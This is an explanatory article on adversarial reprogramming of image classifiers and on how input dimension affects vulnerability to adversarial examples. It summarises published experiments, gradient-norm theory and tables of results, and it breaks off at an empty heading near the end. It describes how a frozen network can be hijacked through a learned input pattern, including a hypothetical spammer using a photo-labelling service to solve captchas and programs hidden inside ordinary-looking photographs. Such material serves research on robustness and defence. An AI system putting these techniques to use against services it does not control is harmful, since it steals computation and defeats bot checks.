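# Input dimension and how easily a neural network can be repurposed through its input

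## What it means to repurpose a network through its input

Adversarial reprogramming makes a trained neural network do a task it wasn't trained for. It changes the network's input and how its output is interpreted, but not its weights, the millions of numbers set by training. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) introduced the idea. For each task, it used a single pattern, added to every input, to make image classifiers count squares or read handwritten digits. The work grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. A common explanation of adversarial examples is that large inputs give an attacker more numbers to alter. Whether a larger input also makes a network easier to reprogram is a separate question, and answering it requires distinguishing between several quantities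 that are called "small" or "dimension".

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A classifier is a function that takes a list of d numbers, where d is the input dimension, and returns one score per class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so a 32 by 32 image has d = 3,072 and a 224 by 224 image has d = 150,528. For sound, the numbers are successive samples of a waveform, so one second at 16,000 samples per second has d = 16,000.

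Training uses a loss, a number that is high when the scores favour the wrong class. The calculation that gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight can also give its derivative with respect to each input value. These d input derivatives form the input gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each pixel slightly to increase the loss.

To make an adversarial example, an attacker starts with an input x that the network classifies correctly and looks for a perturbation δ, smaller than a limit ε, that makes the network's answer for x + δ wrong. The attack is untargeted if any wrong answer will do. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a targeted attack as one in which the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance.

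Both kinds normally require a fresh calculation for each input. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single pattern, calculated once and kept under a fixed size limit, can change a network's answer on most natural images. Each of the six networks tested had its own pattern, which changed its answers on 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 10 on the usual 0 to 255 pixel scale. Most of the changed answers were among a few dominant labels.

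### The three parts of a reprogrammed model

Like a universal perturbation, a program in the sense used here is one fixed pattern for all inputs. Its purpose is much more demanding, because it has to make the network produce the right answer for each input on a task other than the one the network was trained for.

The construction has three parts. An input map turns an example of the new task into something of the shape the model accepts. The frozen model computes its usual scores. A label mapping then translates the original classes into answers to the new task. In the 2018 version, the input map places a small image in the middle of an empty large one and adds the program

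P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W holds one trainable number per input value, and M is a mask that is 0 where the small image sits and 1 everywhere else (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). The tanh function keeps every entry of P between −1 and 1, the full range of pixel values those networks expect. To train W, the user runs labelled examples of the new task through the model, computes the loss against the translated labels and updates W by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights fixed. After that, the user only has to store P, add it to each new input and look up which new-task label the model's output corresponds to.

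Elsayed and colleagues give a hypothetical example of abuse. A photo-hosting service labels the pictures its customers upload. A spammer pastes a captcha, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, into the middle of a specially computed frame and uploads the result. The service returns a label such as "goldfish", which stands for the letter K on the spammer's private list. The service's owner has paid for the computation, and the spammer hasn't had to break into the service.

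A program can be a trainable border around the new image or a trainable pattern laid over the image itself. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) calls the first padding and the second watermarking. Label mappings vary too. The 2018 mapping was arbitrary, with the first ten ImageNet classes standing for the ten digits. *Model Reprogramming* (2022) describes two improvements: matching classes by how often the model gives each answer before reprogramming, or learning the matching along with the program.

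What an accuracy figure means depends heavily on the mapping. *You Only Reprogram Once* (Li, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) left the program at its untrained starting value and fitted only the mapping, which scored each new class as a weighted sum of all 1,000 scores from an ImageNet network (ResNet-18). This averaged 68.6 per cent across twelve datasets, while programs trained for 200 rounds together with a learned linear mapping averaged 56.3. Training the input can still help: on photographs of house numbers, the trained programs reached 82.1 per cent, against 72.3 for the mapping alone. But a good score from a model with a rich label mapping is weak evidence about its program, whereas with an arbitrary mapping nearly all of the adaptation has to come from the program.

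Fine-tuning, the more familiar way to reuse a network, continues training on the new task and changes some or all of the weights. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning as fitting the model to the task, and reprogramming as fitting the task to the model. The number of values to train in reprogramming depends mostly on the size of the inputs and outputs, and hardly at all on the size of the network. Fine-tuning also requires a copy of the model that can be altered, whereas reprogramming leaves the model unchanged, so a single copy can serve its original users and a reprogrammer at the same time.

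### Small in what sense

A program can be small because it changes few input values, changes each value only a little, or has few trained parameters. None of these implies another. A sticker on a stop sign changes few pixels but may change them completely. A standard adversarial example changes nearly all pixels by amounts too small to see. A program that brightens a whole 224 by 224 image by one learned amount has a single trained parameter but alters 150,528 values.

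Many published programs are small only in the last of these senses. A frame around a 28 by 28 digit in a 299 by 299 colour image covers 265,851 of the 268,203 input values, about 99 per cent, and may change each of them across the full range. It is small only compared with the tens of millions of weights in the network. Elsayed and colleagues also obtained working programs when they limited the number of values changed or the change per value, with some loss of accuracy.

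The count of trained parameters should include the label mapping. A mapping that computes scores for 100 new classes from the 1,000 original scores has 100,100 trained parameters, about two thirds as many as a program covering an entire 224 by 224 image.

### Dimension in what sense

Program size, the number of input values the program may change, is a property of the attack and can vary while the model's input dimension d stays fixed. A 32 by 32 image inside a 224 by 224 frame leaves 147,456 values for the program, and a 128 by 128 image in the same frame leaves 101,376. Comparing these two setups varies program size but does not directly test the effect of input dimension. If the experimenter keeps the small image fixed and moves to a model with larger inputs, both quantities increase, and we cannot tell from the result alone which of them mattered.

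The distinction also matters in theory. In *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming*, Ye, Chen and Liu (2026) write the input map as x + Mθ, where θ is a list of p trainable numbers and M determines where they go in the d-dimensional input. When M is a simple mask, p is the program size. They ask how many labelled examples are enough for the learned program and label mapping to come within an error ε of the best pair available. For fixed-depth models built from linear layers and simple on-off units, their upper bound is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the sum of p and a term for the complexity of the label mapping, divided by ε². This rate includes p but not d, so a larger program may need more data to learn well. The bound does not show how good the best available program is, which could improve with p, with d, or with neither.

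"Dimension" can also describe a set of inputs. A flat sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional set in a three-dimensional space, because one can move along it in only two independent directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, apply this idea to the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with high confidence. The dimension of such a set cannot exceed d but may be far lower. It depends on the trained network and has to be estimated by sampling, whereas the model's specification gives d directly.

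### Measuring a perturbation

A norm turns a perturbation, a list of d changes, into one number. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the changes. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared l2 norm divided by d. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare images of different sizes.

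These measures behave very differently as the input grows. A common limit in research on 32 by 32 images is an l-infinity norm of 8/255 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, which equals eight steps on the original 0 to 255 scale. An attacker who changes every value by the full 8/255 gets the following results.

| Measure | 32 by 32 colour image (3,072 values) | 224 by 224 colour image (150,528 values) |
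|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| l2 | 1.7 | 12.2 |
| l1 | 96 | 4,722 |
| MSE | 0.00098 | 0.00098 |

The l2 length is the change per value times the square root of d, so for a fixed change per value it grows sevenfold when the side of the image does. If the l2 length is instead fixed at 1.7 and spread evenly over the larger image, each value can move by only about 1.1 steps out of 255. Anyone who claims that larger images are easier to attack therefore needs to specify the norm, because a larger image allows a longer perturbation under a fixed l-infinity limit or a fixed MSE, but not under a fixed l2 limit.

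No norm accurately measures how large a change to an image looks to a person. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that changing one corner pixel has the same size under the l-infinity norm as changing every pixel by the same amount.

### How tiny changes add up

The simplest reason to expect trouble from large inputs comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Consider a linear model, whose score is the sum of each input value times a weight, written w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε, the attacker does best to move every value by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then rises by

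ε × m × d,

where m is the average absolute weight. With ε = 8/255 and m = 0.01, that comes to about 0.96 for 3,072 values and 47 for 150,528. The largest change to any one value is the same in both cases.

Random noise has no such effect, because when the signs are random most of the contributions cancel and the typical change in score grows only with the square root of d. For equal weights of 0.01, this change would be about 0.02 and 0.12 in the two cases. The harm comes from changes that all push the score the same way, and the weights (or, in a deep network, the input gradient) give the direction for each input. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved every pixel by 0.25 in the harmful direction, the error rate of a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent.

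For a deep network, the argument is only approximate. When an input changes slightly, the loss changes by roughly the dot product of the input change and the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If each entry of the input can change by at most ε (an l-infinity limit), the largest possible value of this dot product is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient.

The weak point is the assumption that m stays constant as d grows. Tanay and Griffin object that the ordinary score w·x also grows with d, so the perturbation is no larger relative to it. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling the classifier on 99 per cent of test digits took a perturbation with an l2 length of 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones, which is nearly the same change per pixel. I think this refutes the claim that a high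 d is enough by itself. It is less informative about photographs, where higher resolution adds detail that enlarging a digit does not. The size of the gradient entries also depends on how the weights are initialized. If typical entries shrink like one over the square root of d, the total effect still grows, but only as the square root of d.

Deep networks are also less linear than assumed in the argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the line passed through many of the regions in which the network is exactly linear, more than lines in random directions did. Using the signs of the gradient is still an effective way to construct an attack, but the linear explanation of why it works is at best incomplete.

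Reprogramming needs that nonlinearity. In a linear model, the score for an input x with program θ is w·x + w·θ, and the second term is the same for every x. As Elsayed and colleagues observe, the program can then push the model towards one class or another, but it cannot change how the model processes the input. A universal perturbation can succeed with such a push, but reprogramming takes more, because a digit reader that always answers "seven" is right only about one time in ten. In a deep network, the program acts like an adjustment to the thresholds of the first layer's units, so it helps determine which units switch on for which inputs. A larger program can shift those thresholds further because its contributions add up in the same way, but the shift is useful only if the later layers, whose weights are unchanged, separate the new task's classes.

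## ImageNet classifiers made to count squares and read digits

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the unchanged layers of a real network can separate the classes of an unrelated task. They used six image classifiers with public weights, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Three belong to Google's Inception family and three are ResNets, with 50, 101 and 152 layers. Their top prediction is correct for 76 to 80 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Every network received 299 by 299 colour images, so the input dimension d was 268,203.

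### Training the program

The simplest new task was counting squares. Elsayed and colleagues drew 36-by-36-pixel pictures, each with one to ten white squares placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. They put each picture in the middle of the large frame and filled the rest with the program. They reused the first ten ImageNet labels as numbers, so "tench" meant one square, "white shark" three and "ostrich" ten.

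For a training picture whose correct answer is y, they minimised

−log P(h(y) | X + tanh(W ⊙ M)) + λ‖W‖².

Here X is the full-size image with the small picture at its centre, h(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for y, and P(h(y) | …) is the probability the network gives to that label. The first term is zero when the network gives the right label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. The second term penalises large entries in W to reduce overfitting. λ was 0.01 or 0.05 in the main experiments.

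The tanh keeps pixel values within the allowed range, but it flattens out for large entries of W. At an entry of 3 its slope is only about 0.01, so changing W further barely changes the pixel. The penalty on W also helps by keeping entries in the range where training can still change the program. Elsayed and colleagues used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each parameter separately, with a learning rate that started at 0.05 and decayed. The method doesn't need the mask M, which they included to make pictures of the programs easier to read.

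Finding a program takes a lot of computation. Each program for reading digits took 60,000 updates of 400 images each. That is 24 million forward and backward passes through a large network, enough to go through the 60,000 training digits 400 times.

Each update also needs the gradient at the input, which the optimiser computes by working back through all the layers. An attacker using this method must therefore have the network's weights, as Alex Shepherd points out in a guest post on the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper. Training the program on another network doesn't look like an easy way round that requirement. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* (2018), a blog post that replicated the method, reports that when a program made for ResNet-18 was applied to AlexNet, an older classifier, AlexNet labelled almost every digit "jigsaw puzzle".

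### Counting, digits and small photographs

The other two tasks used standard datasets. MNIST contains 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and trucks. The accuracies below are percentages of test images classified correctly. Random guessing would score about 10%.

| Network | Counting | Digits | Digits, pixels shuffled | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, pixels shuffled | Digits, untrained network |
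|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.93 | 97.5 | 97.1 | 69.1 | 55.8 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 97.2 | 66.8 | 56.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.94 | 97.4 | 96.8 | 67.2 | 55.1 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.63 | 95.3 | 96.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.43 | 96.6 | 96.8 | 63.0 | 56.1 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.66 | 95.0 | 97.2 | 58.6 | 56.1 | 93.3 |

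The counting scores are striking but provide little evidence of generalisation. There are only 58,650 ways to place one to ten squares on 16 positions, and training used millions of pictures, so nearly every test picture had probably appeared in training. The digits are a better test. For every network, accuracy on new digits was within 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on the training digits, so the programs hadn't simply memorised their examples. The replication got a similar result with ResNet-18, which scored 96.8 per cent with a frame and 97.9 per cent with an enlarged digit instead.

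The reprogrammed ImageNet classifiers did less well on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was 59 to 69 per cent, roughly what fully connected networks trained for the task usually achieve, according to Elsayed and colleagues. Fully connected networks are much cruder. Every unit takes input from the whole image, and they lack the convolutional layers that make modern classifiers good at photographs.

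The arbitrary labels may account for some of the shortfall. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* describes reprogramming ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with ten arbitrary labels, which gave an accuracy of 61.8 per cent. Assigning each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels to the CIFAR-10 class that most often received it before any reprogramming raised accuracy to 67.6 per cent. As the post concedes, this is hardly reprogramming any more. The network is still doing its original job when it labels a truck "trailer truck" and the mapping converts that to "truck".

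### Why a linear model cannot be reprogrammed

Elsayed and colleagues point out that a program can only push a linear model towards one class or another, whatever the image. The score of class k is

s_k = v_k·x + u_k·θ.

Here v_k and u_k are the class's weights on the new image x and on the program θ, and the term u_k·θ is the same for every image.

A little algebra turns this into a condition on the frozen weights. Suppose that image x should get class j and image x′ should get class k. The program must then make s_j larger than s_k for x, and s_k larger than s_j for x′. Adding the two inequalities cancels every term that contains θ and leaves

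(v_j − v_k)·(x − x′) > 0.

If the weights violate this for even one such pair of images, no program can get both right, however large it is.

If each square in the counting task adds a fixed amount a_k to the score of class k wherever it appears in the picture, the condition requires a_k to increase with the number that class k represents. "Ostrich", the label for ten, must gain more from each extra square than the label for nine, and so on down. Ten unrelated labels would fall into that order by chance about once in 3.6 million tries. A user who can choose freely among 1,000 labels might find ten in the right order, but the order would then come from the label mapping, since the program cannot produce it.

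A program added to the input can change what a network computes if the network's units switch on and off. For example, a toy network might have three hidden units. Each one receives the number of squares n plus its own program value, and it outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output layer combines the three with fixed weights 1, −2 and 1. With program values of −2, −3 and −4, the network outputs 1 for three squares and 0 for any other count. With −5, −6 and −7, it detects six squares instead. If the units were linear, n would cancel and the output would be the same for every picture.

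In a real convolutional network, each first-layer unit sees only a small patch, so most first-layer units that see the digit don't see the frame. The digit and the frame interact mainly in later layers, where units draw on wider areas. However, the program can shift the effective threshold differently at each position, which ordinary training of a convolutional layer can't do because the layer normally has one threshold per filter, shared across the whole image.

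Nonlinearity makes reprogramming possible but doesn't guarantee its success. Elsayed and colleagues cite two earlier results that make its success less surprising. Raghu and colleagues (2016) showed that the number of distinct output patterns along a single path through input space can grow exponentially with a network's depth. Chunyuan Li and colleagues (2018) found that networks can often learn a task well even when training can change the weights only within a low-dimensional subspace. A program makes this kind of restricted change, because it is equivalent to adjusting first-layer thresholds.

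### Digits with no strokes

The networks may have been able to read digits because digits, like photographs, have edges and curves, which an ImageNet classifier detects well. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the MNIST images, which destroys every stroke. The shuffle has to be the same for every image, because otherwise only the amount of ink would distinguish a 1 from an 8. They then trained programs for the shuffled digits with the same settings as before.

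Accuracy hardly changed, and it rose in four of the six networks. The programs for digits therefore don't rely on a resemblance between the digits and the photographs.

The result was different for CIFAR-10, where shuffling the pixels lowered accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points. Inception V3, which had done best on the ordinary photographs, lost the most. All six networks scored between 55 and 56 per cent on the shuffled photographs, which suggests that they had differed on the ordinary ones because some used spatial structure better than others. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because Elsayed and colleagues tuned each network's training settings on the shuffled photographs.

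### Adversarially trained and untrained networks

Adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples, adds such examples to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Elsayed and colleagues found that it made no practical difference when they reprogrammed an Inception V3 network to read digits. Accuracy was 97.52 per cent with adversarial training and 97.53 per cent without it.

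They offer several likely reasons. A program can be large, while adversarial training usually covers only small perturbations. The program's goal also differs from that of the attacks used in training, and a defence learned on photographs may not carry over to inputs that look nothing like photographs. The experiment doesn't separate these reasons. Its program could take any pixel value, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training would stop a faint program.

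Most networks with random weights were much harder to reprogram. Five of the six reached between 10 and 45 per cent on digits, and two were barely better than guessing. The replication's untrained ResNet-18 got 44 per cent. Elsayed and colleagues concluded that the original task matters. But the sixth network, a 50-layer ResNet, reached 93.3 per cent untrained, less than two points below its trained counterpart, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a network must first learn something useful.

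The settings also differed between the trained and untrained networks. The untrained ones had a weaker penalty on W and fewer training images, between 4.8 and 20 million rather than 24 million. I doubt that this accounts for a gap of 80 points. Elsayed and colleagues suggest another explanation, that random weights may be badly scaled, so that signals grow or shrink too much as they pass through the layers. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazić, 2022) supports this. It got untrained networks to read digits nearly as accurately as the trained ones of 2018 by suitably initialising the layers that rescale signals.

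Elsayed and colleagues couldn't determine why scores were low for the random networks and modest on CIFAR-10. There may be no good program for that network and task, which would be a limit of expressive power, or a good program may exist that gradient descent fails to find. Overfitting wasn't the main problem on CIFAR-10, because accuracy on the training photographs was only 60 to 73 per cent, at most four points above test accuracy.

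The distinction matters for input dimension because extra input values could help either by making better programs available or by making an adequate program easier to find. A score alone doesn't show which happened, and later attempts to predict failure, such as the one by Zheng and colleagues (2021) that Englert and Lazić discuss, also look at input gradients.

### Smaller and fainter programs

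Elsayed and colleagues also restricted the full-frame program, in tests with only Inception V3 and digits. Accuracy fell slowly at first as they allowed the program fewer pixels.

| Share of pixels in the program | Program size (input values) | Accuracy on digits (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 265,851 | 97.5 |
| 55 per cent | about 147,500 | 96 |
| 24 per cent | about 64,400 | 95 |
| 5 per cent | about 13,400 | 83 |

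Discarding three quarters of the program raised the error rate from 2.5 to 5 per cent. Going from 24 per cent of the pixels to 5 per cent raised it to 17 per cent. Most of the frame was surplus for this task, and the error rate rose sharply only when the program covered somewhere below a quarter of the image. There is only one accuracy for each size, so we can't tell where the sharp rise began or how much a second training run would have changed the figures.

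In a separate test, the program could change each pixel value by at most 10, 6 or 3 per cent, which makes it nearly invisible. If these are percentages of the full pixel range, the tightest limit is about 8 steps out of 255, the same as the common limit for adversarial examples. Reprogramming still worked, but less accurately.

The most elaborate test hid the digit too. Elsayed and colleagues chose one ImageNet photograph and added to it

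α tanh(shuffle(X) + W ⊙ shuffle(M)),

then clipped the result to the legal pixel range. The shuffle scatters the digit's pixels so that nobody can recognise it, and the mask moves with them, so the program still leaves those pixels alone. The number α shrinks the digit and the program together. What remains looks like an ordinary photograph, yet the network's label gives the digit. Over the faint programs and the hidden ones together, accuracy ranged from 77 to 96 per cent.

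Hiding the digit is harder than making the program faint. The photograph is the same every time, so it acts as one more constant pattern alongside the program. Only a faint scatter of 784 pixels, less than 1 per cent of the image, varies between inputs, and the network must use it to choose among ten labels. The program therefore has to make the network sensitive enough that very small differences in the input change its answer to the correct label. Adversarial examples rely on a similar sensitivity.

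The size of the input may explain this result, but Elsayed and colleagues did not test the same limit on a model with a smaller input. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changes of 3 per cent across 265,851 values have an l2 length of about 15.5, compared with only 1.7 for a 32 by 32 colour image. Because small changes add up, a faint program should have far more influence on the larger image.

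The results for small programs cannot replace that comparison either. A program of 13,400 values has about as many values as a 67 by 67 colour image, but it acted on a network trained on 299 by 299 photographs. A classifier built for smaller images would have different weights and gradients, so it might not reach a similar accuracy of about 83 per cent. Isolating the effect of d would require training similar networks at several input sizes, with the number of program values and the limit on each held fixed.

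## Image size and the size of input gradients

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, trained similar networks at several input sizes, although they were studying adversarial examples and not programs. They first calculated that a small perturbation, with its size limited separately at each input value, should raise the loss of a network with d inputs in proportion to √d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they kept the average weight constant as the input grew.

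### The loss change under a fixed budget

For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by about g·δ, where g is the input gradient. An l-infinity limit of ε applies to each input value separately, so the attacker can maximize every term g_iδ_i at once by setting each δ_i to ε times the sign of g_i, as in the linear model. Each term then equals ε|g_i|, and the loss rises by about their sum, ε‖g‖₁.

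An l2 limit applies to all the input values together, so a larger change to one leaves less room to change the others. The attacker raises the loss most by pointing δ along g, which increases it by ε‖g‖₂. In general, when the lp norm of the perturbation is limited to ε, the largest increase in the loss is ε times the lq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested how well this approximation describes real attacks. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of adversarial training and with penalties on the gradient, then attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, brings the perturbation back within a set limit, here 0.5 per cent of each pixel's range. The share of images whose label changed depended almost entirely on the network's average gradient norm, regardless of the training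 method. The gradient at the original image thus accounts for much of the attack's effect, even though PGD recalculates the gradient at every step.

### Gradient entries at initialisation

When a unit multiplies each of its d inputs by a random weight and adds the results, the sum is typically √d times as large as a single term, because the weights have random signs and most of the terms cancel. Standard initialisation keeps the sum from growing with d by drawing weights with a typical size of 1/√d. The derivative of the unit's output with respect to an input is the weight on that input, so it also has a typical size of 1/√d. The gradient's l1 norm adds the absolute values of d such entries, so it is about d × 1/√d = √d.

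For an untrained network, this answers Tanay and Griffin's objection that the ordinary score grows along with the effect of the attack. The terms in the ordinary score mostly cancel, while the attacker chooses the signs of the perturbation so that its terms add up. Training can change this by aligning the weights with patterns in the data.

In a deep network, an input value affects the output along many paths. Take a fully connected network with two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ units. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its total input if that is positive and zero otherwise. There are n₁n₂ paths from one input value to the output. The derivative is a sum over the active paths, in which each path contributes the product of its weights. The usual initialisation for ReLU networks gives the three layers of weights variances of 2/d, 2/n₁ and 2/n₂, and both ReLUs on a path are active about a quarter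 of the time. The weights are independent with mean zero, so the cross terms between different paths average to zero. The mean squared derivative is then

n₁n₂ × (2/d × 2/n₁ × 2/n₂) × 1/4 = 2/d.

The widths of the hidden layers and the depth of the network cancel out. A third hidden layer would contribute a factor of n₃ for the additional paths, a variance of 2/n₃ and a factor of 1/2 for its ReLU, which multiply to 1.

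For other layouts, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use a random walk that starts at the output and steps back through the network, choosing with equal probability among the units that feed the current one, until it reaches an input value. The probability of ending at a particular input value is proportional to the mean squared derivative there. These probabilities add up to 1, so the l2 norm of a score's gradient has the same typical size for any d and any layout. If all input values have the same pattern of connections to the output, each has probability 1/d and the l1 norm grows as √d. Fully connected networks meet this condition exactly, and convolutional ones nearly do, except at the edges of the image.

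The independence from architecture has limits. The proof doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNets, whose shortcuts carry signals past some layers without applying random weights. Average pooling, which replaces a block of neighbouring values with their mean, also weakens the gradient's growth with image size. Averaging *a* values gives each a fixed weight of 1/*a*, smaller than random weights of about 1/√*a*, which shrinks the gradient by a further factor of √*a*.

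Suppose a network's layers reduce a 224 by 224 image to a 7 by 7 grid and then average the 49 positions, while the same layers reduce a 32 by 32 image to a single position. In theory, the averaging shrinks the gradient for the larger image sevenfold, exactly cancelling the growth in its l1 norm due to image size. In tests on CIFAR-10, average pooling did make trained networks harder to fool, but they remained more vulnerable than the theory predicted, and their gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation.

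A first-order estimate also leaves open whether the gradient stays much the same over the distance an attacker has to cover. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, settle this for a class of random convolutional networks that choose between two labels by the sign of their output. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient has an l2 length of at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Its length therefore stays above 2C/3, and following it over that distance changes the output by at least

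2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3,

which is enough to reverse the sign.

The distance doesn't depend on d, but the l2 length of an image of given brightness grows as √d, so the necessary change shrinks as 1/√d relative to the image. Daniely and Mehalel also prove that a single gradient step is enough. Their result requires a fixed number of layers that don't widen too much, and smooth units instead of ReLUs. The earlier paper *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) needed no restriction on width, but the adversarial examples in its result were farther away, and it gave no method for finding them.

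### From 32 to 224 pixels

A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, so the square-root law predicts a loss change seven times as large under a fixed l-infinity budget. The table shows this calculation for gradient entries of exactly 1/√d.

| Quantity | 32 by 32 | 224 by 224 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 | 49 |
| Size of each gradient entry | 0.018 | 0.0026 | 1/7 |
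| l1 norm of the gradient | 55 | 388 | 7 |
| l2 norm of the gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Loss change, l-infinity budget of 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 7 |
| Loss change, l2 budget of 1.74 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 1 |

Only the ratios matter here, because a loss change of 12 is far too large for a first-order approximation. A sevenfold loss change also doesn't mean that seven times as many images are vulnerable. If an attack already fools half of the small images, it can fool at most twice that share of the large ones.

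Under a fixed l2 budget, the law predicts no rise at all. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that larger inputs make networks more vulnerable to attacks in any lp norm, because they let the budget grow with the image:

ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p).

For the l2 norm, this budget grows as √d, and the entire predicted rise comes from the larger budget. They justify the scaling by what people can see. The l2 length of a natural photograph also grows as √d with resolution, so the scaling keeps the ratio of perturbation to image constant. Whether larger images are more vulnerable in the l2 sense thus depends on whether that ratio measures visibility well.

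### Networks after training

The law describes networks with random weights, and training could remove the dependence on d. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying each pixel into a block. They trained a separate network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training. All the networks had eight convolutional layers and the same number of parameters. On larger images, the filters sampled pixels spaced farther apart, so they covered the same part of the picture. The attack could change each value by up to 0.08 per cent of the pixel range, about a fifth of one step on the 0 to 255 scale.

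Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information and doesn't make the image harder to classify robustly. A network could average each block of copies and then classify the original small image. If no copy can change by more than ε, the average of a block can't either, so this network would be exactly as robust at 256 pixels as at 32. Any rise in vulnerability must therefore come from the networks that training produces.

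With ordinary training, the average l1 norm of the gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at all four sizes. Stronger adversarial training reduced the dependence on size and eventually removed it. Accuracy fell only slightly until the dependence had nearly gone, then fell quickly, although attacks too faint for people to see still worked.

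At a given accuracy, adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size. Adversarial training therefore had much the same effect as shrinking the enlarged photographs back to 32 pixels. To test whether shrinking images would be just as good a defence, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, starting at 256 pixels a side, and shrank them. Vulnerability again rose with size, but adversarial training achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the full-size photographs than on the small ones, because the networks could learn to make robust use of detail that shrinking removes.

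After about 50 passes through the data, the l1 norm of the gradients on the training images fell steadily and no longer depended on image size, even without adversarial training. On test images, the norm kept rising during training and still grew as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the large gradients they had at initialisation.

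The loss function probably explains part of this gap. Its gradient combines the gradients of the class scores, with coefficients that approach zero as the probability assigned to the correct class approaches one. A network that has fitted its training images assigns nearly all the probability to their correct classes, so the loss gradients on those images are small whatever the image size. On test images, it sometimes assigns high probability to a wrong class, which makes the coefficients large. A small loss gradient doesn't prove that a network is robust, because multiplying all the scores by ten changes the loss and its gradient without changing any predicted label.

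### A relation that first reverses

Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, found a less regular pattern. They resized MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. The networks, trained in the ordinary way, had one convolutional layer for the digits, three for the house numbers and seven for CIFAR-10. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the network still classified correctly after an attack.

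Under three attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, including PGD, this share first rose with image size and then fell. It did not rise at first under the fourth, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a change of small l2 length that produces a wrong label. Sun and colleagues suggest that networks with very small inputs overfit, noting that their ordinary accuracy was also lower.

The initial rise doesn't refute the square-root law. Very small images lack detail that the task needs, so shrinking images that far makes the task harder as well as reducing d. The CIFAR-10 comparison by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues avoids this problem by using no images smaller than the original 32×32 pixels. The law also concerns the size of the gradient, whereas the share of images still classified correctly after an attack depends on both the gradient and the gaps between class scores.

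A separate experiment gives another reason to doubt that the smallest networks were truly less robust than slightly larger ones. Sun and colleagues widened their networks, which improved resistance to the gradient attacks but not to Carlini–Wagner. They concluded that widening had only made the gradients smaller, not the networks truly more robust. The initial rise with image size shows the same pattern, so it may also reflect gradients that were harder to exploit. The later fall appears under all four attacks and agrees with the law's direction, but it doesn't confirm a square root, because a success rate can fall with d in many ways.

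### Newer architectures

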